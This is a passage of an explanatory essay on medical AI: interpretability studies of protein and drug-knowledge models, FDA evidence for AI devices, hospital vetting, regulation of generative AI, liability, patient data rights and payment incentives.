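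Altman's laboratory used attention maps on ESM-2, a model trained on proteins, where the tokens are amino acids. Nayar, Tartici and Altman (2025), in *Paying attention to attention*, added up how much attention each amino acid received from all the others:

$$s_j = \sum_i A_{ij}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, averaged over the 14 maps in a layer. In the first layers, every position receives a similar total. Around layer 10 of the model's 33, a few positions usually receive far more attention than the rest. Trypsin, a digestive enzyme, has three such positions.

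These positions tend to be near the active site, the part of a protein where its chemical reaction happens. About 41 percent were within 8 ångströms of one (less than a millionth of a millimeter), compared with 4 percent of randomly chosen positions. This is striking because the model had learned only from amino acid sequences. It could help biologists guess where the active site is in unstudied proteins. But attention only shows where information could flow, so these positions may not have affected the output. A stronger test would change them and see how the model's predictions change.

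Sparse autoencoders address a different difficulty, which is that the numbers inside a model rarely have one meaning each. A single number may contribute to "blood thinner", "Tuesday" and "French". A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the model's numbers as a combination of a few features from a very large list. For instance, it might turn 4,000 numbers into 50 active features out of 50,000. Researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and name it, for example, "drugs that slow warfarin's breakdown". They can also switch the feature off and see whether the output changes. In the warfarin example, this could show whether the advice depended on the enzyme or just on the drug's name. The names are human guesses, though, and the rewriting always loses some information.

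Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked for drug knowledge in two small LLMs based on Llama with another method, activation patching. They asked which of two compounds was a "vasoconstrictor" (something that narrows blood vessels), with ergotamine as the right answer. Then they changed the question to "bronchoconstrictor", which made the other compound right. While the model worked on the changed question, they replaced some of its internal numbers with those from the original and measured how far its preference moved back:

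$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{changed}}}$$

$D$ measures how strongly the model prefers ergotamine. If $D$ is 4 for the original question, −4 for the changed one and 2 after patching, then patching recovers 6 of the 8 points lost, an effect of 0.75. An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change $D$, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

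Patching the name of the drug class had a large effect, averaging up to 0.76, in roughly the first ten of the model's 32 layers. This shows that the information enters the model's computation there. It is less clear that the knowledge is stored there, because copying the numbers for a phrase so early is close to retyping the phrase.

The paper's other main result is weaker. A simple classifier could separate drug classes such as "alpha-agonists" and "alpha-antagonists" almost perfectly from the model's numbers, even before the first layer. At that point the numbers encode only which words are in the text, so the classifier may only have detected the difference in spelling. Methods like these can locate a fact such as a drug's class, but they are still far from explaining a whole prescription review.

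### Testing instead of explanation

Some people doubt that medicine needs such explanations. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) sets out this view before arguing against it. The cardiologist Eric Topol points out that doctors already accept black boxes, such as electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression. The philosopher Alex John London adds that doctors prescribed aspirin for almost a century without knowing how it worked, and that lithium's mechanism is still uncertain. On this view, what matters to patients is evidence that a treatment works. London thinks that if simpler models are less accurate, as Altman suggested in 2015, a blanket preference for them is a "lethal prejudice".

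Hatherley and colleagues reply that accuracy helps patients only if clinicians use a system well. Suppose clinicians working alone are right 75 percent of the time. With a black box that is right 90 percent of the time but that they trust in only half of cases, they reach about 82.5 percent. With a simpler model that is right 85 percent of the time and that they always follow, they reach 85 percent. Hatherley and colleagues also doubt that there is always a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They have little faith in explanations added to a black box afterwards, because these only approximate what the model does.

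The adoption argument is sound, but it depends on how clinicians behave, and the experiments since 2022 are not very encouraging. Explanations often made clinicians more willing to follow AI, which is good when the AI is right, but there is much less evidence that they helped clinicians notice when it was wrong. London's emphasis on testing therefore seems right for bedside decisions. Altman's mandate, however, is about science, where the aim is often to learn how something works. Even perfect predictions from a protein model would give biologists only part of what they need if they learned nothing about proteins from it.

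The comparison with aspirin is imperfect because a tablet is the same in every hospital, while a model's inputs vary. One good test result is therefore not enough. Testers also have to know what to look for. Comparing error rates in patients over and under 80 would have exposed the faulty pneumonia model before any clinician used it, but only if someone had thought to divide the patients by age, which inspecting the model could have prompted them to do.

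## Testing, regulating and paying for medical AI

Testing can replace explanation only if AI devices are actually tested. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public records of all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024 in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. The records reported a clinical study of performance for 505 devices, stated that there had been none for 218, and gave no information for the other 180.

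| Design of the clinical study | Devices | Share of the 505 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective (uses existing records or scans) | 193 | 38.2% |
| Prospective, not randomized (follows new patients) | 41 | 8.1% |
| Randomized (assigns by chance who gets the device) | 12 | 2.4% |
| Not stated | 259 | 51.3% |

Only 53 of the 903 devices, about 6 percent, had a clearly prospective study. The true number may be higher, since half of the reported studies had no stated design.

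The evidence is thin mainly because 97 percent of the devices reached the market through a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This usually doesn't require a trial in patients, and the older device may not have had one either.

Altman cited this study in his Senate testimony, but only for the fact that over 75 percent of cleared AI tools are for medical imaging. He took this to reflect "strong performance in pattern recognition". The figure shows what companies have built and the FDA has cleared, which is weaker evidence of performance, and the rest of the study gives reason to doubt that many of these tools have been shown to work in patients.

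A newer count by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, is even lower. They could link only 34 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. This is probably an undercount, because they found the registrations through links in the FDA's summaries, which would generally miss trials registered after clearance. But even with ten times as many trials, most of the devices would not have one.

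Some evidence suggests that the gap matters. In Windecker and colleagues' data, makers recalled 2.6 percent of the devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8 percent of those reported to have none. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) also found that devices with missing information on clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. However, two thirds of the recalled devices included hardware, compared with a quarter of the others, and a recall for a faulty part is weak evidence of how well the AI works.

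### Why a good score may not help patients

A device helps only if it stays accurate in a new hospital, its output reaches someone in time, that person responds correctly, and the response benefits the patient. Benchmarks usually measure only accuracy, often on data similar to what the developers used.

More than half of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis but raised an alert for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients. Suppose 70 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis. The model would catch 23 of them and produce 180 alerts, so about one alert in eight would be correct. Staff who see seven false alarms for each real one will probably start to ignore the alerts. A correct alert also doesn't help if the doctor has already started antibiotics.

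People can also lose much of the benefit of a model that gives good answers. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized experiment with 1,298 members of the public. Each participant read descriptions of medical problems, then tried to identify the condition and decide what to do, such as stay at home or call an ambulance. Some used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked.

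The LLMs alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the LLMs identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 percent, no better than the control group. They often left out important details, and when the model gave several suggestions, they did not always pick the right one.

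The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully. The models are also old now, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But the result is a good reason not to use exam scores, like those in the comparison with pharmacists, to predict what will happen when patients or doctors use a model.

### Vetting inside a hospital

If the FDA does not require a trial in patients, the hospital that buys a tool is often the last place where anyone can check it. At Stanford Health Care, a team of AI and medical experts assesses tools before the hospital uses them. Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Standing on FURM Ground*, where FURM stands for fair, useful and reliable models. The team reviews the ethics of a tool, simulates how much it would help, projects its costs, and plans how to monitor it.

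The simulation covers what happens after the model gives its output. Suppose a tool flags 40 patients a day who may have blocked arteries in their legs, but the clinic can see only ten. A more accurate model would help the clinic choose the right ten, but the clinic still couldn't see the other 30, and the money might be better spent on another nurse. Two of the first six tools the Stanford team assessed moved on to planning and implementation.

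Patients have a say through the hospital's patient and family advisory council. Altman told the Senate that the team's recommendations "don't necessarily stop deployment" but lead to a fuller discussion of training and monitoring. This flexibility also lets a hospital buy a product despite a bad review.

Altman also said the process shows that internal governance is "effective, scalable, and necessary", and that every healthcare organization should have something similar. But the experience of one rich academic hospital can't show that the process is scalable. If an assessment takes 400 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, a hospital that considers 20 tools a year would spend $800,000. That is minor for a hospital with billions in revenue, but almost 3 percent of revenue for a rural hospital that takes in $30 million, which could be its whole operating margin. The rural hospital also may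 not have a data scientist to do the work.

The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to address such infrastructure and resource barriers, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Sharing the work is probably the most realistic answer. A large center could do the ethical review and technical assessment once and publish them. Each hospital would still have to check the tool on its own patients, as the liver example showed, but this check can be fairly cheap. A hospital could run the tool for a few months without showing anyone the output, then compare the output with what the doctors found.

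Altman made four requests of Congress, mostly to support drug discovery:

- Reward hospitals across the country for contributing de-identified records, and make published biomedical research openly available in full text. His argument for the records was the count of training data by state.
- Pay for computing and research in academic and government laboratories, which study rare diseases that companies overlook.
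- Build up the FDA's expertise in judging drugs that companies develop with AI. Altman helps to lead an FDA-supported center that does this kind of work, so he knows the need well but also has an interest in the funding.
- Train biologists and clinicians to check AI predictions, and computer scientists to understand drug development.

These are sensible requests, but none of them would pay a small hospital to vet its tools.

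### The FDA and generative AI

Generative AI, which includes LLMs, is harder to test than a program that scores X-rays. The FDA's usual approach to software is to test a representative sample of inputs and outputs. For generative AI, the range of inputs and outputs may be "too large for such testing to be practical", according to an FDA passage quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Patients can describe the same chest pain in many ways, and the same question can get different answers at different times.

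In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper suggests judging risk on two scales. As the law firm Covington (2026) describes them, one is what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and the other is what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. An LLM that explains a cholesterol result would be low on both scales, while one that changes a patient's insulin dose without human approval would be high on both.

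The FDA models testing before sale on the training of physicians. A device would first be tested on benchmarks, which are roughly equivalent to written exams, and then go through "clinical confirmation" that it performs as intended. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. The FDA's TEMPO pilot program already exempts some companies from authorization before sale while they collect data from real use. One participant offers cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent.

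Relying more on monitoring seems reasonable for low-risk software, whose mistakes do little harm before someone corrects them. It is less suitable for software that sets doses, because patients would be harmed before the errors were found. Monitoring also depends on somebody noticing the error. A patient who gets a wrong but plausible explanation has no reason to report it, just as doctors had little reason to report two common drugs when a patient's glucose rose.

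The FDA describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance, and the paper leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. It received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

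Stanford scholars have advised the agency twice. In 2025, some of them worked with colleagues elsewhere to write Stanford HAI's *Response to FDA's Request for Comment on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, about chatbots that people use as therapists. They called for benchmarks that draw on clinicians' expertise, technical access to the models that users actually talk to, and a trusted outside evaluator. On October 19, 2026, the last day for comments, sixteen Stanford scholars sent policy recommendations on the discussion paper. The group included Curtis Langlotz, who worked with Altman on the count of training data, but not Altman himself.

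Reuter (2026) reported in early November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that the FDA still planned to develop a policy.

It is unclear whether the FDA has allowed a generative AI device onto the market. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. Yet according to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what the company calls the first medical software with patient-facing LLMs. The app talks patients through changes to their insulin under a plan their doctor sets.

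The app's design is the likely explanation. Another law firm, Steptoe, says that the LLM only handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, and that the FDA cleared the app in the same category as drug-dose calculators. This is a sensible way to limit the harm an LLM can do, because the same numbers always produce the same dose. But if a patient says "I had about 150 this morning, before the juice" and the LLM records the wrong reading, the algorithm will calculate the wrong dose even if it works correctly.

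None of this applies to general chatbots, because companies don't sell them as medical devices. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she considers them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Bean and colleagues tested chatbots of this kind.

### Liability

Suppose an LLM wrongly approves co-trimoxazole for a patient on warfarin, the physician prescribes it, and the patient bleeds. *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?* (Sullivan and Schweikart, 2019) describes how American law handled such cases at the time. A court would ask what a reasonable physician with the same expertise would have done. Because this interaction is well known, relying on the LLM's approval would be a poor defense. The hospital could also be liable, either as the physician's employer or for its own carelessness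 in training and equipment.

The developer faced much less legal risk. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, the maker of a medical device meets its duty by warning the physician, who is supposed to weigh the risks for the patient. The law also tended to treat software as information for the physician rather than as a product that could be defective.

If the LLM correctly warns against the antibiotic and the physician overrides it, the warning stays in the record, where the patient's lawyer will find it. As more physicians use such systems, ignoring one may become harder to defend. Physicians can therefore be liable whether they follow the system or override it, and fear of a recorded warning may push them to follow it when they are unsure. This is worrying because clinicians in the experiments already followed a lot of wrong advice.

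Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and physicians are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups would benefit from this change, but their argument is fairly strong for errors inside the model, which a hospital can't inspect. It is weaker when a hospital uses a tool on patients it was not meant for. Lawsuits over medical injuries mostly come under state law, so FDA rules alone would not decide who pays an injured patient.

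Sullivan and Schweikart also discuss two proposals for spreading liability. One would make everyone involved in making and using the system share the cost of an injury, with no need to prove who was at fault. The other, from the legal scholar Nicholas Price, would require hospitals and clinicians to evaluate an algorithm with due care before relying on it. A process like Stanford's would then be a legal defense as well as good practice, and a small hospital that could not afford one would be more likely to lose a lawsuit.

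### Rights to data, models and papers

Consent forms usually describe a particular use of a patient's data, but AI developers often find other uses later. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, give the example of a patient who agrees to diabetes research and may not foresee that the data could help train a commercial product. One remedy is broad consent to future research, which is practical but vague. Another is a website where patients can change their choices as new uses come up. This gives them more control, but changing a choice does not easily remove what a model has already learned from their records.

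Removing names from medical records only partly protects patients' privacy. The record of an 81-year-old man with a rare muscle disease might match dozens of people in Los Angeles but only one in a small Montana county. This complicates Altman's request for records from hospitals across the country, because the patients most needed to make the collection representative are often the easiest to identify.

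Provenance is also a problem for companies that build a device on someone else's LLM, because the LLM's developer may keep its training data and methods secret. The FDA's discussion paper suggests a "master file", which the developer could submit voluntarily and the agency would keep confidential. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that this is like a capsule maker showing its recipe to the FDA but not to the drug company. This would protect trade secrets and give the regulator more information. But hospitals and patients would still not know what data the model was trained on, and the developers with the most to hide could choose not to take part.

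Medical papers raise a similar conflict. Altman wants full text because abstracts leave out much of what a drug-discovery system needs. An abstract might report that a drug was safe on average, while a table in the paper shows that it built up in the 12 patients with poor kidney function. Many publishers own the copyright and depend on subscription income, so if papers become free to read, research funders or the scientists themselves will probably have to cover more of the cost.

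### Who pays and who saves

According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, payers cover FDA-cleared devices even without evidence that they improve outcomes, and investors value start-ups more for clearance than for proof of benefit. A company that runs a large trial therefore spends money and time on results that may hurt its sales. Insurers could encourage trials by paying more for devices that do well in them.

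Suppose a hospital that is paid per visit spends $100,000 a year on a tool that prevents 30 readmissions. For each readmission, the insurer would have paid the hospital $15,000, and treatment would have cost the hospital $12,000. The insurer saves $450,000. The hospital loses that income, avoids $360,000 in treatment costs and pays for the tool, which leaves it $190,000 worse off. If the insurer instead paid a fixed yearly sum for each patient, the tool would leave the hospital $260,000 better off. But the hospital would also profit from a tool that merely discouraged sick people from coming back.

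AI scribes, which write up a clinic visit from a recording, are easier to sell. Altman told the Senate that early pilots had reduced doctors' after-hours paperwork and improved their relationships with patients. The hospital pays for the scribe and can recover the money if doctors use some of the saved time to see more patients, but insurers then pay for more visits. Altman also expects AI to help make care more affordable, though a scribe could easily improve care while raising total spending.
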